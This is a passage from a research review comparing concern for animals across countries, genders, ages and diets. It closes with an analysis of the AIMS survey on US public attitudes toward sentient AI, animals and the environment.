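Northrope and Ruby (2024), in *Speciesism and Perceptions of Animal Farming Practices as Predictors of Meat Consumption*, gave the six-item Speciesism Scale to 341 people in Australia and 193 in Hong Kong. They found metric but not scalar invariance, so they could test whether speciesism predicted meat eating in both places but not which population was more speciesist. Speciesism predicted how often Australians ate red meat, poultry and fish and whether they intended to cut down, but it predicted only some of these outcomes in Hong Kong.

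Randler and colleagues tested their 20 items with the alignment method, which allows for a few items working differently in some groups as long as most work alike. They concluded that comparing averages across groups was meaningful. But some items correlated poorly with the total score in three countries. In Mozambique, one item had a slight negative correlation with the rest (−.09), and in the Hindi sample another had almost none (−.01). Cronbach's alpha was .92 in Finland but only about .6 in Mozambique and in both Indian samples. The researchers kept all 20 items in every sample to stay consistent with earlier studies.

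Each item counts for a twentieth of the score, so a translation problem that raises a country's score on one item by one point raises its average by 0.05. Seven samples, from Sweden (3.56) to Germany (3.65), lie within 0.09 of each other, so two such items could reverse their order. It would take 17 to produce the gap of 0.85 between Colombia and Iran, so translation problems of this kind are unlikely to explain it. A general habit of agreeing could explain more. Agreement counts as favourable to animals on 13 items and as unfavourable on only seven, so students who agreed one point more with every item would score 0.30 higher.

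Comparisons between women and men in the same country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, because both groups answered the same translation. A mistranslated item usually shifts both groups' averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

### A wider gender gap where women have more power

Phillips, Izmirli and colleagues (2010), in *An International Comparison of Female and Male Students' Attitudes*, surveyed 3,432 students in 11 countries in Europe and Asia. They rated how acceptable they found 43 practices, from keeping pets to cloning, and the researchers combined the ratings into seven indices. Across all the countries, women scored significantly higher than men on two indices, animal welfare and animal rights. Men did not score significantly higher on any index in any country.

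The researchers then compared the gender gap with the United Nations' Gender Empowerment Measure, which combines women's share of parliamentary seats, senior and professional jobs, and income. China and Serbia had no score on this measure, which left nine countries. The table lists these countries' results on the Animal Rights Index, where higher scores mean more concern.

| Country | Women's empowerment | Women | Men | Gap |
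|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | .93 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 8.4 |
| Sweden | .88 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 5.6 |
| Spain | .78 | 59.9 | 52.2 | 7.7 |
| Great Britain | .76 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| Ireland | .75 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 3.7 |
| Czech Republic | .62 | 55.9 | 51.4 | 4.5 |
| Macedonia | .55 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 3.0 |
| South Korea | .50 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 3.2 |
| Iran | .33 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 2.5 |

Empowerment explained 62% of the variation between countries in the ratio of women's scores to men's. It explained 44% on the welfare index and 46% on an index of attitudes to animal experiments. It was not significantly related to the gender gap on 13 world issues such as poverty and racial equality, so women in Norway and Sweden do not seem to just give stronger answers on every good cause.

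Phillips and colleagues call their explanation "emancipated female empathy". They argue that women who depend on men tend to adopt men's attitudes, while independent women can express the greater empathy for animals they already have. They cite Baxter and Kane's 1995 survey in five countries, in which women who depended more on men held views closer to men's, but that survey was about gender roles, not animals. Randler and colleagues offer a similar explanation but admit that it is somewhat counterintuitive. If women care more about animals because society trains them to nurture, equality should shrink the gap between women's and men's concern.

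The averages in the table don't fit the explanation well. If independence freed women to show empathy, women should score highest where they have the most power. But Swedish women scored lowest of the nine groups of women, and Norwegian women scored only about two points higher than Iranian women. The Scandinavian gaps are wide mainly because the men scored so low. However, the averages come from different translations, so they are a weak basis for any conclusion.

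Differences in recruitment could also explain why the gender gap was wider in countries with higher empowerment scores. In most countries, student volunteers invited people on campus to take part in a "social survey", so that animal lovers would not be more likely to agree. In Norway and Sweden, the researchers instead e-mailed whole student populations. Only about 3% and 5% responded, and around 80% of the respondents were women. If the e-mail appealed especially to women who love animals, it would have widened the gap in the two countries with the highest empowerment scores. Great Britain also had a wide gap despite recruiting on campus, but its sample included only 54 people, about 18 of them men.

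In a 22-country survey, Randler and colleagues found wider gender gaps in attitudes to animals in countries with lower scores on the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, where lower scores mean less inequality. Their estimate implies a gap about half a standard deviation wider in Sweden than in India. Measurement noise explains little of this difference. If alpha is a fair guide to reliability, correcting for noise raises the gap from 0.29 to 0.38 standard deviations in the Hindi sample and from 1.02 to 1.14 in Sweden.

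However, recruitment again differed between more and less equal countries. All nine samples surveyed only online came from countries with an inequality score of .18 or lower, and every sample from a more unequal country filled in paper questionnaires. Students who choose to open a survey link may have stronger feelings about animals than students who are handed a questionnaire in class.

The published figures also don't match each other. The results table has minus signs, meaning that men scored higher, for four samples: Mozambique, one of the two Spanish cities, Greece and Belgium, where their lead was a full standard deviation. With those signs, the statistic for how much the gender gap varies between samples comes to about 300. Randler and colleagues report 122, which is the result if women scored higher in all 24 samples. Either the minus signs are mistakes, perhaps because some samples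 coded the genders the other way round, or the analysis left them out. With each sample counted equally, inequality and the size of the gap correlate at about −.56 if women scored higher everywhere, but only about −.15 if the minus signs are right. Mistakes in the table seem more likely, since Phillips and colleagues found no country where men had a significant lead, but the link with inequality is less secure than it appears.

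The 11-country survey also shows why diet is an imperfect sign of concern for animals. More women than men were vegetarian (6% against 2%). But among students who avoided some animal product, 49% of women gave their own health as the main reason and 14% gave animal suffering, compared with 26% and 21% of men.

### Moral circles in 36 countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the 30-entity Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 students in 36 countries, counting the United Kingdom as one. The average total was 46 out of 90, almost the same as in the first American study. Differences between countries accounted for only 4% of the variance, and differences between students in the same country accounted for the rest.

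Kirkland and colleagues found no significant relation between the size of people's moral circles and their country's wealth per person, general prosperity, democracy, homicide rate or Gini coefficient, the standard measure of economic inequality.

More trusting students had larger moral circles. The researchers measured trust with one item, "I completely trust most other people", and an increase of apparently one standard deviation in trust went with a rise of 0.88 points on the 90-point scale, so the link is real but very weak. It also held only within countries. The estimate between countries (0.25) is well within the range of chance, although Kirkland and colleagues write that they found a clear link there too.

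We can learn little about animals in particular from this study, because the researchers analysed only the total score. Animals make up six of the 30 entities and can contribute at most 18 of the 90 points. Women scored 46.2 and men 44.8, a gap of only 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 on the 20 items about animals.

A total score for moral concern can also hide differences in what people care about. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people value the natural world with how much they value human outgroups, using surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least a quarter of respondents put nature above human outgroups, and about 35% did the reverse. People were more likely to put nature first in countries with better environmental records and higher human development,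 which combines health, education and living standards. National traits explained 5 to 7% of the variance.

These results are compatible with those of Kirkland and colleagues, because people in richer countries could give more weight to nature and less to distant humans while their total scores stayed the same. But Law and colleagues measured concern for nature as a whole, and someone who wants to protect forests and rivers may not object to factory farms.

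### Why countries and people can show opposite patterns

Kirkland and colleagues also asked students how large the gap was between the richest and poorest people in their country. Students who saw a larger gap than their compatriots did had smaller moral circles. In countries where students saw a larger gap on average, their moral circles were, if anything, larger, but this result was not statistically significant (*p* = .08).

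An invented example shows how both can be true. Three countries each have three respondents, who rate the wealth gap from 1 to 7 and receive a moral expansiveness score.

| Country | Perceived wealth gap | Moral expansiveness | Average gap | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 44, 42, 40 | 3 | 42 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 48, 46, 44 | 4 | 46 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 52, 50, 48 | 5 | 50 |

Within each country, people who see the gap as one point larger score 2 points lower. Between countries, an average perceived gap one point larger goes with an average score 4 points higher. Analysing all nine people together without accounting for country would give an estimated rise of 1 point, which is wrong both within and between countries.

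The patterns can differ because countries differ in many other ways. Perhaps country C has a free press that reports on both inequality and cruelty to animals. That would raise both of its averages, but it could not explain why one citizen of C differs from another who reads the same newspapers. Researchers therefore estimate the two patterns separately:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

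Here *x* and *y* are the predictor and the outcome for person *i* in country *j*. The coefficient β<sub>W</sub> compares people with their own country's average, β<sub>B</sub> compares the country averages, and *u* represents other differences between countries. In the example, β<sub>W</sub> is −2 and β<sub>B</sub> is 4.

The emancipation theory has the same gap in its evidence, because it is about individual women but the data on animals compare countries. A direct test would compare financially independent and dependent women within one country to see whether the independent women care more about animals.

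### Religion, region and city life

Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy*, used a 2021 survey by the animal rights organisation Mercy For Animals, which covered 20,802 adults in 23 countries. Respondents rated their personal connection to particular farm animals from 1 (none) to 7 (strong). In India, Hindus rated their connection to cows 0.58 points higher than other Indians did. In Indonesia and Malaysia, Muslims rated their connection to pigs 1.78 points lower than non-Muslims did.

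Hinduism discourages eating cows because it treats them as sacred, while Islam discourages eating pigs because it treats them as impure. A food taboo is therefore weak evidence of moral concern for an animal unless one knows the reason for it. Feeling connected to an animal is also not the same as moral concern for it, since a person can revere cows as holy without thinking much about what they feel.

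Bryant and colleagues found no significant difference in connection to pigs between countries where people eat them and countries where they do not, but these national averages largely concealed that Muslims felt least connected to pigs. They classed Indonesia and Malaysia as pig-eating because people there consume enough pork to pass the threshold, so Muslims in those countries counted toward the pig-eating average. Connection to goats also did not depend on whether people in a country eat them, possibly because people who live among goats both know them and eat them.

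One national trait, the strength of animal welfare laws, did predict support for protecting farm animals. World Animal Protection, a campaign group, grades countries' laws from A to G, and each grade lower was associated with about 0.14 points less support on a seven-point scale. The figure rose to 0.19 when the researchers controlled for national wealth and for respondents' age, gender and education, so wealth does not explain the association. They note that public concern may lead to stronger laws, that laws may shape opinion, or both.

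The nearest evidence on collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, is a comparison of Eastern and Western countries. Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* summarises a study of speciesism in 23 countries, apparently based on the same Mercy For Animals survey. People in the eight Eastern countries agreed more with statements that put human needs first, and people in the 14 Western countries were more likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions. But these countries also differ in religion, wealth and farming, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of collectivism or any of the others. The researchers checked that the statements had mostly the same meaning across cultures, but the failure of scalar invariance between Australia and Hong Kong is still a reason to be careful when comparing Eastern and Western averages.

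The study's correlations are more reliable. More liberal respondents were less speciesist, to the same degree in East and West. Women were also less speciesist than men, and this difference was slightly larger in the West, which matches the pattern in the student surveys. In both regions, people who believed more strongly that animals have feelings were less speciesist.

The link between perceived feelings and moral standing seems to extend well beyond rich Western countries. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) reports on 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, who judged the minds and moral standing of various entities. In all six countries, moral standing was most closely related to how far people thought an entity could feel pleasure and pain. This result concerns which beings people value rather than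 which people care most, but it makes it plausible that perceived sentience would also predict differences between people in all six countries.

Evidence on whether city life predicts concern for animals is indirect. Nelder and colleagues (2026) asked 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities across 15 countries whether animals have thoughts and feelings. Urban children and adolescents were more likely than rural ones to say they do, according to the Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* (2025). But the study measured beliefs about animals' minds, not concern for animals, so rural children may care as much or more. City life also varies within countries, so comparing highly urban nations with rural ones would be a poor way to study it.

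### Students and online panels

Students make these surveys feasible because a professor in each country can recruit a few hundred of them at almost no cost. But they are younger and better educated than most people in their country, and many live in cities. Where few people attend university, students are also a smaller elite, so a comparison of students in Mozambique and Finland involves social class as well as nationality. Universities may also make students from different countries more alike, in which case the 4% of variance that Kirkland and colleagues found between countries underestimates the figure for the general population.

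The students in the 22-country survey differed in age between countries, with an average of 19 in New Zealand and 40 in Australia. Many of the respondents studied psychology, education or biology, and 65% were women. Randler and colleagues warn against reading too much into the differences between countries.

Online panels of adults only partly solve the problem of unrepresentative samples. The 23-country survey set targets for age and gender, but its Indian respondents reported an average of 15.6 years of education and its Thai respondents 16.4, far more than is typical in either country. The Dutch average of 9.6 years is implausibly low, which suggests that people understood the question in different ways.

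## Age: how concern for animals changes from childhood to adulthood

Researchers can learn little about age from the student surveys, but those who include children find large differences. Young children prioritize humans over animals much less than adults do, and this seems to change mainly in adolescence. It is harder to establish whether people learn to rank species or come to think less of animals because they eat them.

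### Meat-eaters and vegetarians from age 8 to 74

*The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 571 Germans aged 8 to 74, about a quarter of whom were vegetarian or vegan. Children and adolescents filled in paper questionnaires at school in 2024. Adults answered online in 2022, after finding the survey on social media or in forums for vegetarians and vegans. Everyone rated how okay it is to eat animals, from 1 (really not okay) to 6 (really okay), and completed the six-item Speciesism Scale, which was worded more simply for those at school.

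The researchers fitted a separate curve for each diet group, without assuming that views change at a steady rate with age. At age 8, both meat-eaters and vegetarians tended to say that eating animals is not okay and scored low on speciesism. Meat-eaters were more likely to call eating animals okay than not okay from about age 10, and more likely to score 3 or above on speciesism than 1 or 2 from about age 17. Vegetarians and vegans of all ages mostly rejected meat-eating and scored low on speciesism.

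Among people aged 8 to 25, acceptance of meat rose fastest at around age 14 and speciesism at around 17, but both ages are rough estimates, with 95% ranges of 9.5 to 24 for meat and 13.5 to 22.5 for speciesism. The ages at which meat-eaters moved into the "more speciesist" group also depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. That cutoff, a speciesism score of 3, is below the scale's midpoint, so the group includes people who mostly disagreed with the items.

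The switch from school to online respondents at about age 18 also complicates the age comparison, because it comes close to the steepest rise in speciesism and coincides with a change in the scale's wording. Vegetarians who join forums may also be unusually committed, which would widen the gap between adult diet groups. However, these problems cannot explain why meat-eaters' views already differed between ages 8 and 14, since all of these respondents answered at school.

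Male respondents and religious respondents were more accepting of meat and more speciesist. The half of the sample who lived with pets were less speciesist, and there was weaker evidence that they were less accepting of meat.

### Children's choices between humans and animals

Experiments with younger children show an even greater contrast with adults. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats to save. The boats carried different numbers of humans, dogs or pigs, and respondents could also say that they couldn't decide. Given a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs. Most children also saved ten pigs over one human, while most adults saved one human even over 100 dogs or pigs.

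In a second study, the researchers asked children and adults which boat a man who always does the right thing would save. Children again favoured humans less than adults did, so they were not just reporting which animals they liked.

Paruzel-Czachura, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, also found that children in Poland favoured humans over animals less than adults did. They showed 170 children aged 6 to 9 a runaway train and LEGO figures of humans, dogs and chimpanzees, and asked where the train should go. The children also favoured humans less than adults did when only a snack was at stake.

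Adults might favour humans because they value intelligence more than children do. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a story about magical snow that had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so. The researchers told respondents that all the humans and monkeys could feel pain and emotions equally. The table shows the percentage of respondents who saved the human minus the percentage who saved the monkey.

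| Human and monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever human, less clever monkey | 77 | −12 | 71 | 27 |
| Both clever | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| Both less clever | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
| Less clever human, clever monkey | 16 | −5 | 16 | −19 |
| Clever human, even cleverer monkey | 20 | −41 | 9 | −45 |

Adults strongly favoured the human over the animal even when the two were equally intelligent, while children showed a much weaker preference or none. Differences in how much children and adults value intelligence therefore cannot fully explain the gap between them.

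Some of the gap may come from children answering less consistently, since guessing would move their figures toward zero. Spanish children, unlike Spanish adults, showed no clear preference for saving five less clever people over one clever person, though the two groups did not differ significantly in the choice between one human and five monkeys. But guessing would not explain why children favoured the cleverest monkey by more than 40 points.

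The Polish study also raises doubts about pets as a predictor. It defined contact with the animals as having a dog, regularly seeing a friend's or relative's dog, or ever having seen a chimpanzee. Contact had almost no relation to how much children favoured humans (β = −.04). Among adults, the relation was weak and in the opposite direction from the German result (β = .07). The studies don't necessarily conflict, because living with a pet is a closer relationship than visiting a zoo. People who already care about animals are more likely to get a pet. Children usually don't make that decision, but parents who get a pet may also teach their children to care about animals.

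### Are adolescents more speciesist than adults?

*How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (McGuire, Fry and Faber, 2025) compared 89 British adolescents, average age 13.5, with 113 adults. The adolescents were more speciesist than the adults and set a lower standard for how people should treat farmed animals. The two groups judged meat-eating about equally acceptable.

McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, also included 100 children aged 9 to 11. Among the children, 39% thought eating animals was okay, compared with 70% of adolescents and 56% of adults. Adolescents and adults were more likely than children to argue that eating meat is natural, necessary, or acceptable if the slaughter is humane. With gender and opinions about meat held constant, adolescents scored 0.49 points higher on speciesism than adults and 0.62 points higher than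 children. Children and adults did not differ significantly.

This last result is weak. The published degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered 202 people. The study had 189 adolescents and adults, so if all of them were included, only 13 of the 100 children were. *The development of speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022), an earlier comparison of 479 people, found that children aged 9 to 11 were less speciesist than young adults and older adults.

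The evidence for a peak in adolescence should also be treated with caution. The two 2025 articles probably share data, since each includes 113 adults with an average age of about 44. The adults in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals* came from the online panel Prolific, and 16% of them were vegetarian or vegan, compared with about 7% of British adults and two of the 76 adolescents, so they may have cared more about animals than British adults generally do. Controlling for opinions about meat reduces this problem but may not remove it.

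These results don't show a single pattern. Speciesism is low in childhood and higher by the late teens. After that it seems to fall in Britain, but it kept rising among German meat-eaters. German vegetarians' scores stayed low throughout. The evidence within childhood is also mixed. Age made no difference among the Polish children aged 6 to 9, but *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which four-year-olds placed more animals at the centre of their moral circles than ten-year-olds did.

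### Children who choose to be vegetarian

If German children's diets and moral views are unrelated, it may be because parents decide what most children eat. In *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) therefore studied "independent vegetarians", children who give up meat although their families eat it, and compared them with children from vegetarian families and children who ate meat. They asked 385 American adults about their childhood diets in one study and tested 236 American children aged 8 to 11 in another.

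The last column below gives the gap between independent vegetarians and meat-eaters in standard deviations. The adults are grouped by their childhood diet, but their scores are from the time of the survey.

| Measure and sample | Independent vegetarians | Family vegetarians | Meat-eaters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism (1–7), adults | 1.29 | 1.51 | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| Speciesism (1–7), children | 1.85 | 1.82 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
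| Social dominance (1–7), adults | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Social dominance (1–7), children | 2.08 | 2.10 | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| Empathy and compassion (0–112), adults | 77.4 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 0.42 |
| Empathy and compassion (0–112), children | 62.6 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 0.29 |

Independent and family vegetarians did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Among the adults, independent vegetarians were significantly less speciesist and more empathetic than meat-eaters. Among the children, the only significant difference was that family vegetarians were less speciesist than meat-eaters. The children who were independent vegetarians had nearly the same average speciesism score as family vegetarians, but there were only 64 of them, and their difference from meat-eaters was not significant (*p* = .09).

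The real gaps may be larger. The children's versions of the scales were noisy, with a Cronbach's alpha of only .60 for social dominance orientation and .69 for speciesism. In the adult study, 101 of the 177 people who had eaten meat as children had since become vegetarian. Excluding them raises this group's average social dominance orientation from 1.90 to 2.20.

A child's reason for being vegetarian mattered more than who made the choice. The 75 children whose main reason was animal welfare scored 0.75 standard deviations lower on speciesism than all the other children and 0.41 lower on social dominance orientation, but they were not significantly more empathetic.

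These results make it less certain that diet groups think alike in childhood. The American meat-eaters were already about half a standard deviation more speciesist than the vegetarians at ages 8 to 11. The German analysis could easily have missed a gap this size, because averages of 1.8 and 2.3 both round to 2, which it classified as "less speciesist".

### Learning to rank species or justifying meat

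Marshall and colleagues suggest that children learn from parents, teachers and peers that humans rank above animals. They also consider other explanations, for example that young children do not yet understand that helping one being can mean failing another. The social-learning explanation fits the rescue experiments well. In them, adults put humans far ahead of dogs, chimpanzees and monkeys. People in the United States, Spain and Poland don't normally eat these animals, so a need to justify eating meat cannot directly explain the adults' choices.

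Bagus and colleagues favour an explanation that gives diet a larger part. According to a model by Piazza, Simpson and McGuire, young children can eat meat and care about animals without discomfort because they know little about how farms and slaughterhouses work. Adolescents learn more and have more control over their food, so they feel a conflict, which they can resolve by giving up meat or by deciding that animals matter less. In support of this, the 2022 British study found that adults who classed farmed animals as food also tended to think people need not treat them as well. Children showed no such link, according to Faunalytics' *Learning Not To Care About Animals*.

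The order of changes in Germany also fits the theory, since acceptance of meat rose fastest about three years before speciesism did. But the age ranges overlap so much that the true order could be reversed. One common version of the theory, that people justify eating animals by playing down the animals' mental capacities, fits the American boat experiment poorly. Caviola and colleagues note that the children and adults in that experiment rated the intelligence and sentience of dogs and pigs about equally.

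Family vegetarians offer a partial test of whether avoiding meat makes people value animals more, because many did not choose their diet for moral reasons. In the adult study, only 27 of 97 gave animal welfare as their main reason, compared with 92 of 111 independent vegetarians, yet the two groups were about equally low in speciesism. The result fits this idea, but vegetarian parents may also teach their children to value animals.

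The flat line for German vegetarians is ambiguous for a different reason. Not eating meat may have kept their speciesism low, or vegetarians who became more speciesist may have gone back to eating meat, joining the other group. In the second case, the gap in speciesism between the two diet groups would widen even if diet had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

Many young people stop eating meat and then start again. In *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026) asked 1,063 British adults aged 18 to 26 about their school years. Nearly half had thought about giving up meat, and about half of those had done so, some for only a few days. In a follow-up survey, nearly 90% of those who had stopped and answered the question had eaten meat again, mostly because of taste, health, convenience or social influence. Parental support was the strongest predictor of whether participants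 had managed to stop. Beliefs about animals evidently lead some young people to change their diet, but diets also change for unrelated reasons.

Learning to rank species better explains why favouring humans is so common among adults, while diet may help explain why meat-eaters and vegetarians come to view animals differently. To measure the effect of diet, researchers would have to follow the same children for several years. If eating meat changes beliefs, among 10-year-olds with equal speciesism scores, those who keep eating meat should become more speciesist than those who stop. Even then, something else, such as a new group of friends, could change both diet and beliefs.

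### Age and generation

All of these comparisons also cannot separate the effects of age and year of birth, because older people in a survey taken once also belong to earlier generations. In the invented example below, people born earlier are more speciesist in 2025. The second-to-last column shows what a second survey of the same people would find if speciesism rises with age, and the last column shows what it would find if each generation keeps its views for life.

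| Year of birth | Score in 2025 | 2045, if people change with age | 2045, if generations differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1985 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Both explanations fit the 2025 scores, so only the second survey can distinguish them. Even the second survey can fail to do so if attitudes change across society. Suppose that speciesism rises with age, but campaigns against factory farming lower everyone's score by 0.5 between the surveys. The 2045 scores would then be 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, the same as if speciesism differed only by generation.

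Generational differences are unlikely to explain the changes in adolescence, because German 8-year-olds and 14-year-olds were born only six years apart. They are a much more plausible explanation for differences among adults. In a 2024 YouGov survey that McGuire, Sabet and colleagues cite, 17% of Britons aged 18 to 24 said they were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 8% of those aged 50 to 64. Today's young vegetarians and vegans may keep their diet or return to meat as they get older, and younger adults' greater concern for AI may likewise last or fade.

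## The AIMS survey: animals, the environment and AI rated by the same people

The surveys of nationality, diet and age covered only concern for animals. The AIMS survey asked the same US adults about animals and AI, and about the environment for comparison, so researchers can check whether the people who care most about animals also care most about AI. In 2021, respondents showed much less concern for sentient AI than for animals or the environment, but those who cared more about one tended to care more about the others. The researchers suggest that concern may spread from animals to AI, but their evidence for this is weak, partly because the sample probably included only about six vegans.

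The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, takes a side on the subject. Two of its researchers, Pauketat and Anthis, write that it sees artificial sentience as "an important frontier of moral circle expansion". The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data, which makes it harder to select only convenient results. They also predicted the result for each of 77 items, giving a range they were 80% sure would contain it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021*, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2022) report that 53 results fell inside the range, 18 above it and six below. If the ranges had been well judged, about 62 results would have fallen inside them. The public showed more concern for AI than the researchers expected, so the results did not simply confirm their expectations. But none of these precautions protects against one-sided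 wording, and all nine statements about how people should treat sentient AIs favour the AIs.

### Waves and trends

| When | US adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | First main wave |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | Second main wave |
| May–July 2023 | 1,099 | One-time supplement on AI safety, regulation and language models |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | Third main wave |

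The Sentience Institute ran another wave and supplement in 2025. In 2024 it also surveyed 1,510 people from Prolific to compare the two panels.

The polling company Ipsos recruited the main samples to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. It could not fully match income and education in 2021, so the researchers gave more weight to people from under-represented groups. Weighting makes a sample more representative but its estimates less precise, because the results depend more heavily on a few people. The 1,232 respondents in 2021 gave about as much precision as 942 unweighted ones would have. The loss was much smaller in 2023, when 1,169 respondents were equivalent to 1,109 unweighted ones.

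Public opinion changed little between the first two main waves, although OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons and found nine significant changes after correcting for the number of tests. Americans felt more threatened by AI, attributed more mind to current systems, reported more exposure to stories and news about AI, and thought sentient AI was more likely within 100 years. They also showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. Agreement that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

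Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People might support a ban because sentient AIs could suffer, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that concern for AI is falling.

### How AI compares with animals and the environment

Respondents rated two statements about each of AI, animals and the environment: that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, and that their welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today. For AI, the first statement specified *sentient* AIs but the second referred to robots and AIs in general, so some respondents may have rejected the second because they were thinking of machines that feel nothing.

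In 2021, 48% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report 2023 figures of 91% for animals and 87% for the environment.

The ranking was stable. Differences between AI, animals and the environment accounted for 24% of the variance in the moral circle answers and 34% in the welfare answers in 2021, and 25% and 29% in 2023. The type of AI mattered much less, accounting for only about 5% of the variance when respondents rated their moral concern for 11 kinds of AI. In 2021, exact digital copies of human brains received an average rating of 3.33 and video game characters 2.46.

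The 48% excludes people who chose "No opinion". On average, 17% of respondents chose it on the six statements about the treatment of AIs, including the one about the moral circle, compared with 4% on the statements about animals. If the moral circle statement was typical, about 40% of the whole sample agreed with it, 43% disagreed and 17% had no opinion. The same adjustment lowers the share who called AI welfare a leading social issue from 30% to 25%, which may be why Pauketat and colleagues report it as 30% in one place and "one-quarter" in another.

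The researchers acknowledge that some of those who did answer may have misunderstood the question, because the survey defined "sentience" but not "moral circle" or "welfare". For example, a respondent who took "moral circle" to mean "things it is wrong to destroy for no reason" could include a forest, a dog and a robot.

### The link between concern for animals and for AI

Pauketat and colleagues found that people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to sentient AIs. They report that all their measures of moral consideration were positively correlated except caution about developing sentient AI, which was unrelated to the others. Their discussion gives the direction of these correlations but not their strength, and in a sample this large even a very weak correlation would be statistically significant.

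The correlation between the two moral circle statements can't be very high, because almost everyone includes animals. The table treats the answers as yes or no and combines the 2021 figure for AI with the 2023 figure for animals. The first column of percentages gives the results we would expect if the two opinions were unrelated, and the second gives those we would expect if everyone who included AI also included animals.

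| Belongs in the moral circle | Opinions unrelated | Closest possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals and AI | 44% | 48% |
| Animals only | 47% | 43% |
| AI only | 4% | 0% |
| Neither | 5% | 9% |
| Correlation | 0 | .31 |

Even the closest possible link gives a correlation of only .31. The two columns differ mainly in whether about 4% of the public would include AI but leave out animals, so a small group of unusual or careless respondents strongly affects the result. The survey's seven-point scoring allows a higher correlation because people who include animals can still differ in how strongly they agree.

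Given these percentages, at least four in five of the people who include sentient AI in their moral circle must also include animals, whether or not the two opinions are related. But at most 53% of those who include animals can also include AI, so including animals is not enough to make someone include AI.

### Agreement bias

Acquiescence bias, a general habit of agreeing, can create a correlation between unrelated attitudes, as well as distort comparisons between countries. In the statements about AI, animals and the environment, agreement always counts as concern, so people with this habit appear to care about all three. Pauketat and colleagues recognise that this bias may have affected their results.

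Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues tested for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by reversing a statement. When it expressed support, 71.0% of respondents agreed, and when it expressed opposition, 36.7% agreed. The two figures would add up to 100% if people responded only to the content, but they add up to 107.7%, so the bias looks modest on average.

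A small average bias can still distort correlations, because the extra 7.7 points measure only the difference between the share of people who always agree and the share who always disagree. The table below reuses the moral circle percentages and assumes that everyone else's opinions about animals and AI are unrelated. All three rows would produce the same total of 107.7%.

| Always agree | Always disagree | Correlation created |
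|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 0% | .03 |
| 9.7% | 2% | .09 |
| 12.7% | 5% | .18 |

The last row is an extreme case, since it assumes that more than half of the people who exclude animals would disagree with any statement. Still, this assumption produces more than half of the highest possible correlation between these two yes-or-no answers.

Other results give mixed evidence about the size of the bias. Most of the statements used to measure caution and support for AI welfare policies begin with "I support", so people with a strong habit of agreeing would score high on both. Yet Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and concern for AI. This suggests the bias is not strong, unless cautious people care less about AI and the bias hid the difference.

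Respondents who agreed that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings were more cautious about sentient AI but, unexpectedly, also showed more moral concern for AIs. Pauketat and colleagues call this result ambiguous and suggest that the single item used to measure the perceived norm may have been unreliable. But random error usually weakens an association rather than creating one in an unexpected direction. A tendency to agree with statements or choose high numbers would explain both associations, though the result could also have other causes.

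The ratings of the 11 kinds of AI are less prone to agreement bias because respondents rated how much moral concern they should show, rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Their correlation with the animal statements is therefore better evidence of a real link than the correlation between the two moral circle statements. People who favour the high end of any scale would still score high on both the AI ratings and the animal statements.

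Researchers could largely remove the bias by wording half the statements against animals or AIs. Someone who agreed with everything would then score near the middle on both.

### Question order and "No opinion"

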